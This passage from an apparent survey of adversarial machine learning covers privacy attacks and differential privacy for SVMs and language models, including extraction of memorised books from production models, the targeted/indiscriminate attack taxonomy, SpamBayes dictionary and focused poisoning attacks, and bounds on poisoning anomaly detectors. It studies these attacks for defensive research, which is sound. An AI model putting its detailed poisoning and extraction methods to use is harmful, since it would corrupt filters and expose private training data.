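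They first proved that changing one of n training examples can move the weights by at most 4LCκ√F/n, adding up the changes in all of them. Here F is the number of features, C sets how heavily training penalises errors, L limits how fast the loss can change, and κ limits the length of an input's feature vector. Dividing by ε gives a noise scale that guarantees privacy:

λ = 4LCκ√F / (εn)

With 100 features, 10,000 examples, ε = 0.1 and the other constants equal to 1, the scale is 0.04. With a million examples it falls to 0.0004.

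Many SVMs instead draw curved boundaries using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel SVM classifies a new input by comparing it with certain training examples, called support vectors, so releasing the classifier directly would publish those examples in full. Rubinstein and colleagues avoided this by replacing the kernel with an approximation built from randomly chosen features. They could then train an ordinary set of weights, add noise and release the result. The random features don't depend on the training data, so publishing them reveals nothing about it.

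Rubinstein and colleagues also proved a limit on combining privacy with accuracy. Suppose a private version must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce outputs that differ from the ordinary SVM's by less than √C/(2n). Then its ε can't be smaller than log((1 − δ)/δ) in the worst case. If it must be that accurate 99% of the time, ε must be at least about 4.6, which is weak protection.

With 10,000 examples and C = 1, this limit applies only to versions that stay within 0.00005 of the original, which is more precision than a spam filter needs. A classifier that closely matches an ordinary SVM can also still be wrong, because the ordinary SVM may itself be poor. Kamalika Chaudhuri and colleagues made SVMs private by adding randomness to the training problem instead of the finished weights, and they measured the private classifier's own error.

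### Privacy attacks on language models in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work concerns membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular document was in a model's training data. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) showed that strong attacks can succeed on pretrained models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. In these attacks, the attacker trains reference models and compares the target model with them.

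An attack that succeeds on average may still fail to identify a given document. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to include. They could then compare their model with the official one, whose training data was otherwise identical, which no real attacker could do. Even so, a standard test that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents caught only 3.8% of documents the model had seen once. The best variant, with a separate threshold for each type of source, caught 31.4%. Evidence accumulates quickly over a collection, though, and 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on it.

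Text that a model has memorised can be far more exposed. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 4% from GPT-4.1. They tested eleven books in copyright on four commercial models, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. A match does not always prove memorisation, because a model can also produce predictable passages it was not trained on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore proposes judging each match against the model's results on comparable text from outside its training data.

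Differential privacy is now feasible for a whole language model, but it considerably reduces accuracy. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters trained from the start with ε of at most 2, under a slightly relaxed definition that allows a tiny probability of exceeding the limit. Tests on about a million training samples detected no memorisation. The model scored 11.24 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while Gemma 3, a non-private model of similar size, scored 39.75. Overall, VaultGemma performed about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. The guarantee covers individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, so it is weaker for information that appears in many sequences.

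Private training can also make a model state more falsehoods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. For articles about AI, an automatic checker rated 37.7% of the model's claims correct after ordinary training, 33.8% after private training with ε = 16, and 31.6% with ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9%.

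## Attacks on one input and attacks on many

The third axis of the taxonomy, which Barreno and colleagues called specificity, is how narrowly an attack is aimed. In their 2006 definition, a targeted attack focuses on a particular input or a small set of inputs, while an indiscriminate attack has a more flexible goal that covers a very general class of inputs, such as "any false negative". For example, a rival who poisons a mail filter to block one contract bid is making a targeted attack, and a vandal who poisons it to block a third of all mail is making an indiscriminate one, though both violate availability.

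Barreno and colleagues described specificity as a continuous spectrum, with attacks on one input at one end and attacks on many at the other. In 2010 they wrote that every axis of the taxonomy is a spectrum, "especially this one". A spammer may need to deliver one exact message, any of ten wordings of it, any advertisement for the same shop, or any spam at all, with no obvious point where targeted attacks end. The number of victims can also vary, from one person to a department to a whole company.

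### How the aim changes the attacker's problem

The word-counting filter from the earlier example blocks every message with more than 5 suspicious words. Suppose a spammer has four advertisements, with 7, 9, 12 and 16 suspicious words. If a client has paid for the one with 16, the spammer must remove 11 words, which may leave little of the advertisement. If any of the four will do, the spammer can pick the one with 7 and remove 2.

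Poisoning shows the same difference. One planted spam with 24 suspicious words raises the cut-off to 7, so the mildest advertisement gets through unaltered. To get the 16-word advertisement through unaltered, the planted spam would need 96 suspicious words.

A spammer with a flexible goal also gets more chances. If each of twenty wordings has a 10% chance of passing, and the chances are independent, at least one will pass about 88% of the time, compared with 10% for a spammer who needs one particular wording to pass. In practice the chances are rarely independent. If all twenty messages contain the same web address, a filter that has learned to block that address will block them all. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2010 that a spammer who tests several campaigns to see which evade the filter must avoid drawing attention by sending too many test messages.

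Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that a small shift in the decision boundary is also more likely to ruin a targeted attack, because the attack depends on how the classifier treats one point or a few. If the filter's cut-off drops from 5 to 4, a spammer who trimmed a single message to 5 words fails completely, while one who sent messages with 3, 4 and 5 words loses only one of them. They therefore suggested adding some randomness to the boundary's placement as a possible defence against targeted poisoning.

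All of this applies to integrity attacks, where an indiscriminate attacker needs only one success out of many possible ones. In the 2006 definitions of availability attacks, a targeted attacker makes the system unusable for one person or service, while an indiscriminate attacker makes it unusable for everyone, which generally takes more errors. The targeted attack may then need less poisoned training data, though it requires some knowledge of the victim's mail, so targeted attacks are not necessarily harder. The Berkeley group tried both versions on SpamBayes, with a focused attack on one message and a dictionary attack on mail in general.

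### Why narrow attacks are harder to notice

In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, blocking one more legitimate message would lower the filter's accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point. Nobody would notice the drop in the statistics, and the recipient may never learn that the message existed. If the filter blocked 2,000 more legitimate messages, users would soon complain. Barreno and colleagues noted that the risks can be even greater when users don't detect a failure.

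Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, studied this problem in image classifiers that keep adjusting themselves to the unlabelled images they receive after deployment. Such a classifier processes images from several users in one batch, so an attacker who submits some of the images can influence how it classifies the others. Without true labels, the operator can't measure accuracy but can watch how often the classifier predicts each label.

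Earlier attacks made the model mislabel a whole class, for example by reading every stop sign as a "go" sign. With ten equally common classes, this would raise the share of "go" labels from 10% to 20%. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack affected only images that carried a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose. It succeeded on around 90% of those images while the label frequencies stayed close to normal. Hiding the attack made it harder to construct. In 99.9% of the optimisation steps, the direction that most improved the attack conflicted with the direction that best concealed it.

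However, an attack can do broader or narrower damage than the attacker intended. For instance, fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated areas.

### A second meaning of "targeted"

A program that reads handwritten digits can mistake an 8 for any of the nine other digits, and an attacker may want a particular one. The early taxonomy, which dealt with only two classes of input, had no term for this preference. When researchers began attacking deep neural networks, which often sort images into many classes, they called attacks that aim for a particular wrong class "targeted".

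Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, listed four goals for an attacker who alters the inputs to a trained network:

- Confidence reduction makes the network less sure of its answer.
- Misclassification changes the answer to any wrong class.
- Targeted misclassification produces an input that the network assigns to a chosen class. The input can be anything, even an image of noise that the network labels as a television.
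- Source/target misclassification makes the network assign a specific existing input to a chosen class.

Their own method calculated how each pixel affects each of the network's outputs, then changed the pixels that would most increase the network's tendency to answer with the chosen digit. It succeeded in 97.10% of attempts to turn one digit into another, changing 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of the 784 in each image.

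In this vocabulary, the "target" is the wrong answer the attacker wants, whereas in the vocabulary of 2006 it is the input the attacker wants the system to get wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a targeted attack as one that moves examples from a source class into a class the attacker chooses, and cites a 2017 paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner for the name. The opposite is usually called an untargeted attack.

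An attacker can be flexible about which input is misclassified, which wrong answer the classifier gives, both, or neither. For example, an attacker might have two images of an 8 and know how many pixels must change for a classifier to misread each one as a 3, a 5 or a 9.

| | Read as 3 | Read as 5 | Read as 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Image B | 40 | 12 | 30 |

An attacker must change 50 pixels to make the classifier label image A as a 9, but only 20 if any wrong label will do. If the label must be 9 but either image will do, the attacker can use image B and change 30. If any wrong label on either image will do, 12 are enough. Let d(x, j) be the smallest change that makes the classifier assign input x to class j. An attacker who is free to choose the input or the wrong class can take the minimum of d(x, j) over x or j, which is never larger than the value for a particular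 input or class.

Carlini and colleagues call an untargeted attack strictly easier than a targeted one in theory, but they found that running a targeted attack for each wrong class in turn sometimes works better in practice than a single untargeted attack. Many untargeted attack programs lower the network's confidence in the right answer, while targeted ones raise its confidence in a particular wrong answer. Neither search is certain to find the smallest change that would succeed.

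### Attack specificity and error specificity

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) gave the two ideas separate names. It kept "attack specificity" for the 2006 axis, which runs from targeted to indiscriminate. It added "error specificity", which is specific if the attacker wants the system to assign an input to a particular wrong class and generic if any wrong class will do. In a footnote, the paper said it did not follow the naming in Papernot and colleagues' paper because that naming "can cause confusion" with the older meaning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, used the same two terms and repeated the warning.

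Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of attack.

| | Any wrong answer (error-generic) | A chosen wrong answer (error-specific) |
|---|---|---|
| **One input or a few (targeted)** | Altering a particular stop sign so that a car reads it as any other sign | Poisoning a classifier so that it labels one particular photograph of a plane as a bird |
| **Any input in a broad class (indiscriminate)** | Poisoning a digit reader so that it makes more mistakes on every digit | Producing any image at all that a network labels as a television |

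With only two classes, the two columns become one, so a spam filter needs only the older axis.

Error specificity also changes the mathematics of a poisoning attack. Let ŵ be the parameters that the learner arrives at after training on the poisoned data, and let L measure how badly a model with those parameters fits a set of labelled examples. The attacker searches for the poison that does one of the following:

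- Error-generic: maximise L(examples with their true labels, ŵ)
- Error-specific: minimise L(the same examples with the attacker's labels, ŵ)

In the error-specific version, the attacker sets the attack's specificity through the labels. An attacker who wants to affect only certain inputs relabels those and keeps the true labels on the rest, so that the search also favours poison that does no damage elsewhere.

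Muñoz-González and colleagues tried both versions on a simple digit classifier trained on 1,000 images. In the error-generic attack, adding fewer than 6% poisoned images almost doubled the overall error rate, with similar increases for all ten digits. The error-specific attack aimed to make the classifier label 8s as 3s. With less than 4% poisoned images, the error rate on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, and most of the misclassified 8s were labeled as 3s. Errors on 3s also rose slightly, though this wasn't an aim of the attack. A small trial on a deep network, with less than 1% poisoned images, had little effect.

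They classified the attack on 8s as targeted because it affects a specific set of inputs. But that set contains every 8 anyone might write, roughly a tenth of all digits, so it is much larger than the "small set of points" in the 2006 definition. Nguyen and Nguyen call attacks on a whole class "class-wise" and attacks on selected inputs "sample-wise". Their comparison of earlier work has one column for whether an attack is targeted (error specificity) and another for its selectivity (attack specificity). Backdoors are hard to classify in any of these terms, because any input may carry the trigger but inputs without it are unaffected.

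### Current usage and the comparison of results

For attacks on trained models, the deep learning meaning of "targeted" is now the usual one. For example, *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, defines a targeted attack as one that makes the model produce a specific incorrect output, and an untargeted attack as one that causes any error.

Papers on poisoning still use the 2006 meaning of "targeted". NIST (2025) describes targeted poisoning as an attack on the integrity of "a few targeted samples", with no mention of a chosen wrong answer. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) tried to clarify this meaning by adding the names "sample-specific" for targeted attacks and "sample-generic" for indiscriminate ones. A reader who moves between the two literatures therefore has to check each time whether "targeted" refers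 to the input or the output.

"Targeted" sometimes means that the attacker chooses both the input and the wrong class. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, studied attacks that make a model assign one chosen test image to one chosen wrong class. The attacker replaces 1% of the training images with altered versions that look the same to a person and keep their original labels. Xu and colleagues ran a standard attack on 100 photographs of planes, aiming at each of the nine other classes, and repeated each of the 900 combinations eight times.

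The average success rate was 78.94%, which isn't comparable with the success rate of an error-generic attack. If the attacker wants the model to label a plane as a bird and the model labels it a ship, Xu and colleagues count a failure. The same poison would have a success rate at least as high, and perhaps much higher, if any misclassification counted.

The attack's success also varied widely with the choice of image and class, which the average doesn't show. It succeeded all eight times for 58.67% of the combinations, but less than 40% of the time for 17.44% of them. An attacker who would accept any combination could almost certainly succeed by choosing an easy one, but an attacker who needs a particular plane labelled as a particular thing may be stuck with a hard one. Images that the model classified correctly throughout ordinary training were generally harder to poison. For some chosen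 classes, the average success rate on such images was as low as 47.28%, compared with 93.83% for images that were difficult for the model to classify. Xu and colleagues argue that evaluations should therefore report results on the hardest images instead of an average over random ones.

Even in the deep learning sense, "targeted" results can measure different things. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines three versions of the risk that an attacker can force a chosen answer: for one pair of classes, for one chosen answer averaged over the classes an input might come from, and across all pairs. An attack might turn 90% of 8s into 3s, turn 40% of all digits other than 3 into 3s, and succeed 25% of the time across all 90 pairs of digits. A paper could report any of these numbers as its targeted success rate.

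Carlini and colleagues advised researchers to test a defence with both targeted and untargeted attacks and to state which they used. The type of attack determines which wrong answers count as a success. To compare two results, a reader also needs to know whether the researchers fixed the inputs in advance, drew them at random or let the attacker pick the easiest.

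## Eight kinds of attack and the SpamBayes experiments

An attack on a learner can be causative or exploratory, can be targeted or indiscriminate, and can violate integrity or availability. Barreno and colleagues treated these as three independent choices, which gives eight kinds of attack. Adding privacy as a third type of violation would give twelve. Their first table of the eight, built around an intrusion detector in 2006, had an entry for every kind except indiscriminate exploratory attacks on availability.

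People who wrote spam filters also classified attacks. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), published the month before that table, divided them into type I, which get spam delivered, and type II, which make the filter block legitimate mail. The two types correspond to integrity and availability. Graham-Cumming also distinguished active attacks, in which the spammer gets feedback, from passive ones, but had no separate category for attacks on training.

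Graham-Cumming's new attack would have belonged to one of the eight kinds. It worked on a filter that retrained on every message it classified. Each attack message contained a single random eight-letter word, and thousands of these messages made every genuine spam word look rarer in spam and therefore weaker as evidence. The attack needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spams delivered, and Graham-Cumming called it impractical.

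The table below gives one attack from the period for each of the eight kinds. Most of the classifications come from the 2010 survey by Barreno and colleagues. The survey did not include Graham-Cumming's attack, the attack by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, or the attack on the traffic detector, but all three fit its definitions.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative, targeted** | The Berkeley group adds junk traffic to a network anomaly detector's training data to hide a later attack on one chosen route | Chung and Mok get Autograph, a program that learns to recognise computer worms, to block traffic to one chosen service |
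| **Causative, indiscriminate** | Graham-Cumming floods a spam filter with one-word spams to weaken all its evidence of spam | Stern, Mason and Shepherd fill spam with common English words so that the filter blocks more legitimate mail |
| **Exploratory, targeted** | Tan, Killourhy and Maxion rewrite two break-in programs so that an intrusion detector sees only normal sequences of system calls | Ordinary denial of service against one chosen machine (no learner involved) |
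| **Exploratory, indiscriminate** | Wittel and Wu pad spam with common words until it gets past a filter | Ordinary denial of service against any of several machines (no learner involved) |

The two exploratory availability cells had the fewest examples. Barreno and colleagues could fill them only with denial-of-service attacks on systems that don't learn. They suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service but can't influence training has easier methods than fooling a classifier. They also imagined an attack on a learner. If an intrusion prevention system blocks any machine that sends intrusions, an attacker can forge intrusions that seem to come from an innocent machine, and the system will block it.

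The 2010 survey also listed only four works across the four causative cells, one of them by the Berkeley group. Most attacks that spammers used were exploratory attacks on integrity, such as padding and disguised words. Barreno explained that the group used the taxonomy to look for neglected kinds of attack and chose to poison a spam filter so that it would block legitimate mail.

That kind of attack had been neglected, but Stern, Mason and Shepherd had tried it in 2004, as Graham-Cumming reported. In their two tests, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%.

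### How SpamBayes scores a message

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They chose it because it relied entirely on machine learning. SpamAssassin, another popular filter, used a similar learner but combined it with hand-written rules, which would probably have weakened the attacks.

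SpamBayes uses a method that Gary Robinson developed from Graham's. It calls legitimate mail "ham" and classifies a message in six steps:

1. **Split the message into tokens.** These include words, parts of web addresses and pieces of the header. SpamBayes records whether a token occurs in a message but not how often.
2. **Score each token.** Let N_S and N_H be the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) the numbers that contain the token w. The raw score is the token's frequency in spam divided by the sum of its frequencies in spam and ham:

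   P(w) = [N_S(w)/N_S] / [N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H]

3. **Smooth the score.** A token that has occurred in only one message, a spam, has a raw score of 1, which is far too confident. SpamBayes therefore mixes the raw score with a neutral value x, giving x the weight of s messages:

   f(w) = [s·x + N(w)·P(w)] / [s + N(w)]

   Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the token. With the default values x = 0.5 and s = 1, the score of the token seen once falls from 1 to 0.75.
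4. **Select the evidence.** SpamBayes ignores tokens with scores between 0.4 and 0.6 and keeps at most 150 of the others, choosing those furthest from 0.5.
5. **Combine the scores.** It uses Fisher's method, a statistical test for pooling independent pieces of evidence. If there are n tokens and χ² stands for the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, then

   S = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln f(w))

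   H = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

   I = (1 + S − H) / 2

S is close to 1 when the tokens point to spam, and H is close to 1 when they point to ham. The message score I runs from 0 (ham) to 1 (spam).
6. **Apply the thresholds.** By default, a message is ham if I is at most 0.15, spam if I is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

If a message has only two tokens, S equals p(1 − ln p), where p is the product of their scores. With scores of 0.9 and 0.8, S is 0.96, H is 0.10 and I is 0.93, so the filter labels the message spam. If the second score is 0.2 instead, one token indicates spam and the other legitimate mail, so I drops to about 0.60 and the filter labels the message unsure.

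### What 101 messages do to a token

Suppose SpamBayes has trained on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and a token occurs in 50 of the ham and 5 of the spam. Its frequency is 1% in ham and 0.1% in spam, so its raw score is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01), or about 0.09. An attacker now sends 101 messages containing the token, and the victim trains on them as spam. The token then occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, or 2.08%, and its raw score rises to 0.0208 / (0.0208 + 0.01), or about 0.68, which changes it from good evidence of legitimate mail to moderate evidence of spam.

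The effect depends on how common the token was before. This table shows smoothed scores for four tokens in the same training data.

| Ham with the token | Spam with the token | In the attack messages? | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Yes | 0.083 | 0.948 |
| 50 | 5 | Yes | 0.098 | 0.674 |
| 1,000 | 500 | Yes | 0.333 | 0.371 |
| 50 | 5 | No | 0.098 | 0.097 |

The scores of rare tokens change the most because they were based on few messages. Nelson identified this as one of two weaknesses in SpamBayes. The other is that SpamBayes estimates each token's score separately, so an attacker can raise thousands of scores with a single message.

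Small changes to many tokens also add up. If a legitimate message has ten tokens that count as evidence, each with the history in the second row, the attack raises its message score from almost 0 to about 0.84. That is in the unsure range, not far below the threshold for spam.

### The dictionary attack

A dictionary attack is a causative, indiscriminate attack on availability. The attacker doesn't know what mail the victim receives, so each attack message contains a huge list of words that might appear in it. Nelson and colleagues tried three lists:

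- the 98,568 words of Aspell, an English spelling dictionary
- the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet discussion posts, which included slang and common misspellings
- every possible token, which no real attacker could send but which shows the most the attack could do

The mail came from a public collection of 92,189 messages, which combined real email from the energy company Enron with added spam. In the main experiment, Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on an inbox of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, plus enough attack mail to make up between 0.1% and 10% of the training set. They then tested it on messages held back from training. When attack mail made up 1% of the training set, or 101 messages, the Usenet version of the attack made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

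Barreno and colleagues published a fuller breakdown in 2010, using smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages. An attacker who controlled 1% of an inbox had sent only about ten of its messages.

| Attack | Ham classified as ham | Ham classified as unsure | Ham classified as spam | Spam classified as spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| Aspell words | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
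| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The poisoned filters caught more spam than the clean one, because the attack raised the scores of words that occur in both spam and legitimate mail. An operator who monitored only how much spam got through would have thought the filter was improving.

The measured damage from the attack depends partly on how "unsure" messages are counted. If they count as mail the user sees, as in the taxonomy, the Aspell attack's false positive rate is 12%, which would still make most people stop using the filter. In the experiments, the Berkeley group considered an unsure label on legitimate mail nearly as bad as a spam label, which raises the rate to about 35%. The stricter count seems reasonable for this filter, because a user who has to sort unsure messages is doing work the filter is meant to do.

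The results are also much worse than theory requires. By Kearns and Li's theorem, an adversary who controls 1% of the examples can prevent any learner from guaranteeing an error rate below about 1%. An attack with the same 1% control caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of its legitimate mail, or roughly 18% of all mail in a balanced inbox. Most of this damage is probably due to how SpamBayes learns, rather than an unavoidable effect of training on a few bad examples.

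The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because it counts messages, and each attack message was very long. Nelson and colleagues noted that at 2% control the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. At 1%, then, the attacker supplied roughly three quarters of the tokens in the training data. SpamBayes was easy to attack this way because it counts a token once per message, however long the message is, so one message can change 90,000 scores as easily as it can change one.

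Justin Mason, who had worked on the 2004 attack, raised the same issue soon after the Berkeley paper appeared. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) wondered how big the messages had to be and suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each one. If the limit were 1,000, for instance, an attacker who wanted each of the 90,000 Usenet words to appear in 101 messages would have to send 9,090 messages instead of 101, which is nearly as much mail as the victim's whole inbox.

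Mason also called the attack very similar to the one from 2004 and had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. Nelson later reproduced four real emails that looked suspiciously like dictionary or focused attacks. They contained strings of words, many of them rare, but no advertisement. Training on them would probably have turned some of those words into evidence of spam, but it is unclear from the emails whether their senders intended this.

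### The focused attack

In a focused attack, the attacker wants the filter to block one particular legitimate email, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker knows or can guess some of the email's words and includes them in the attack messages, which can be far shorter than in a dictionary attack. For a bid, the attacker could start with the names of the competing companies, their products and their employees, especially if bids follow a standard template.

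To simulate this, the Berkeley group picked legitimate emails at random as targets and gave the attacker a share of each one's tokens. The table shows what happened to the targets in the 2010 experiments, where the attacker again controlled 1% of the messages in inboxes of about 1,000.

| Share of the target's tokens guessed | Target classified as ham | As unsure | As spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
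| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

An attacker who guessed only 30% of the tokens kept most of the targets from being classified as ham. Partial guesses work because the scores of the guessed tokens rise a lot, while the scores of the other tokens fall only slightly, as in the last row of the earlier token table.

The first published results were weaker. In the 2008 paper, an attacker who guessed half the tokens and added 100 messages to an inbox of 5,000 succeeded 32% of the time. Barreno's thesis, from the same year, reported a success rate of nearly 100% at the same 2% level, averaged over 200 attacks instead of 20 targets. Neither work explains the difference. One possible cause is the headers, which the group copied from real spam. For the thesis, Barreno made sure the headers describing a message's format matched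 its new body. A mismatch in the earlier tests might have kept SpamBayes from reading some of the attack words properly.

Although the taxonomy puts the dictionary and focused attacks in different cells, Nelson and colleagues showed that they are two versions of one attack. Let p describe what the attacker believes about the words in the victim's next legitimate email m, and let I_a(m) be that email's score after the filter has trained on the attack message a. The attacker looks for

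the a that maximises the expected value of I_a(m), with m drawn from p

Adding a word to the attack message doesn't change the scores of other words, and a higher token score almost always means a higher message score, with exceptions because SpamBayes uses only the most extreme tokens. The attacker should therefore include every word that might appear in the next email. An attacker who knows nothing about that email would need the whole language, for which a dictionary is a practical substitute. If the attacker knows exactly what the email will say, its words are enough. An attacker might also know the victim's profession and use its jargon, which makes the attack neither clearly targeted nor clearly indiscriminate.

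The taxonomy has no separate axis for the attacker's knowledge, but that knowledge affected the results more than anything else in these experiments. With the attacker's control held at 1%, the share of targets that SpamBayes no longer recognised as ham ranged from 22% to 100%, depending only on how many tokens the attacker had guessed. Whether the attack was broad or narrow still mattered to the defender. A defence that tested each message's effect before training on it caught every message from the broad dictionary attack but at most a quarter of those from the narrow focused attack.

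### Attack mail with the correct label

In both attacks, the victim trains on the attack messages as spam. Nelson and colleagues restricted the attacker in this way: the attacker could write any message body but could not choose the label or freely design the headers. They assumed an organisation that retrains its filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on everyone's mail.

The assumption is realistic because the messages are spam. An organisation that trains on all incoming mail will include them, and checking the labels by hand won't expose them, as in the word-counting example. Retraining only on the filter's mistakes would make the attack harder, because the attacker would have to write messages that the current filter gets wrong, but Barreno thought this might not be difficult.

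A user could also delete the attack messages before training. Barreno considered this unrealistic because few users could tell which spam would damage a filter. This argument is more convincing for a focused attack than for a dictionary attack, because an email of 90,000 unrelated words would be easy to spot. The group replied that attackers could adjust their messages to get around simple checks on size or vocabulary, but did not test how well the adjusted messages would work.

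Labels also determine what the attacker can achieve. According to the 2010 paper, getting messages into the training data as ham would help an attacker little with an availability attack but would make integrity attacks easier. *Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009) added an attack that brings spam into the victim's inbox. Nelson's thesis calls this a "pseudospam" attack and says it depends on ham labels. An attacker who controlled less than 10% of the training data could make the victim see almost 90% of the spam the attacker wanted to deliver.

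The dictionary and pseudospam attacks are both causative, and in both the attacker sends email to the victim. The kind of violation the attacker can cause depends largely on how those messages are labeled, and the taxonomy doesn't cover who controls the labeling.

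## How much effort an attack takes

The taxonomy sorts attacks by kind but doesn't measure how hard they are. The SpamBayes experiments measured the effort, but only for the attacks the Berkeley group tried, and a cleverer attacker might have needed fewer than 101 messages. A defender would prefer a proof that no attack of a given kind can succeed with less than a certain amount of effort. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues gave such a proof for the detector described earlier, which accepts any event within a fixed distance of the average of its training data.

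### The cost of moving an average

Suppose the detector has trained on n points with average c and accepts everything within a radius R of c. An intrusion lies outside this boundary, at a distance D from it, so the attacker has to move the centre a distance D towards the intrusion. The best point to send lies on the boundary, on the straight line between the centre and the intrusion. Measured along that line, its position is c + R, so the new average is

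(n·c + c + R) / (n + 1) = c + R / (n + 1)

The first point therefore moves the centre by R/(n + 1). The detector now has n + 1 points, so the next one moves the centre by only R/(n + 2). After i points the centre has moved by

R · [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≤ R · ln(1 + i/n)

This total has to reach D, so the attacker needs

i ≥ n · (e^(D/R) − 1)

If n = 1,000, the attacker needs to plant about 6,400 points when D = 2R and about 19,100 when D = 3R. The number grows exponentially with D because every planted point stays in the average and makes the average harder to move.

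The attacker also has to wait for the detector to retrain. If all 6,400 points arrive before it does, they must all lie on the original boundary, and together they move the centre by only 0.86R. No number of points sent at once can move it by a full radius. For a detector that starts with no data of its own, Barreno and colleagues calculated that moving the centre by three radii takes at least 27 points over four rounds of retraining, 10 over ten rounds, and 8 however many rounds there are.

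The proof assumes a worst-case attacker who knows the algorithm, its features and its current state, and supplies every new point. But it also assumes that the detector never discards a point, which favours the defender.

### Detectors that forget

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, dropped this last assumption. In the simplest case they studied, the detector gives its average a constant weight of n points, so each attack point moves the centre by R/n and the attacker needs only

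i = n · D/R

With n = 1,000 and D = 2R, this is 2,000 points instead of 6,400, and each further radius costs only another 1,000.

The result is the same on average if the detector makes room for each new point by deleting an old one at random. In a later paper, Kloft and Laskov simulated an attack on a detector that instead deletes the old point nearest to the new one. They used 100 training points, 500 attack points and between 2 and 100 dimensions. The centre still moved at a steady rate, and in high dimensions it moved faster than under the simplest rule, even though deleting the nearest point seems safer because it keeps the remaining data varied. When points are spread through many dimensions, even the nearest old point can be far from the new one, so replacing it shifts the average a long way.

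A limit on the attacker's share of the data works much better. Let ν be that share, and let the rest be normal points scattered around the original centre. Once the centre has moved a distance D, each attack point pushes it a further R/n, while each normal point pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when νR = (1 − ν)D, so the centre stops, on average, at

D = R · ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 20% of the data can move the centre by at most a quarter of a radius, however long the attack lasts. More generally, to move the centre by d radii, the attacker must supply at least d/(1 + d) of the data. Kearns and Li's limit, ε/(1 + ε), has the same form because it is also the share at which the attacker's data balance the honest data.

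The table compares the three results for n = 1,000. In the two middle columns, the attacker supplies all the new data.

| Distance the centre must move | Attack points if the detector keeps everything | Attack points if it forgets | Share of new data needed if it forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18R | 197 | 180 | 15% |
| 1R | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2R | 6,389 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 3R | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |

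The first row is the most realistic. Kloft and Laskov collected ten days of requests to a research institute's web server and tested 20 kinds of real exploit against a detector trained on a sample of them. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. At these short distances the exponential curve is almost a straight line, so keeping all the old training data would have added little protection. The exponential bound helps most against intrusions that look nothing like normal traffic, which are probably the easiest to catch.

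The limit on the attacker's share of the traffic was more useful. According to the formula, an attacker needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. For the most distant exploit, with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. Generating that much traffic could take a great deal of effort on a popular site, but might take little on a quiet one.

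This calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting all normal points. In practice, it may reject some of them as the centre moves, and those points no longer pull the centre back, so the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggested that the detector stop learning when its false alarm rate passes a threshold, and found 0.5% workable on their data. With this safeguard, an attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the centre by at most about 0.058 radii on average, compared with 0.053 under the simpler assumption.

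### A general method

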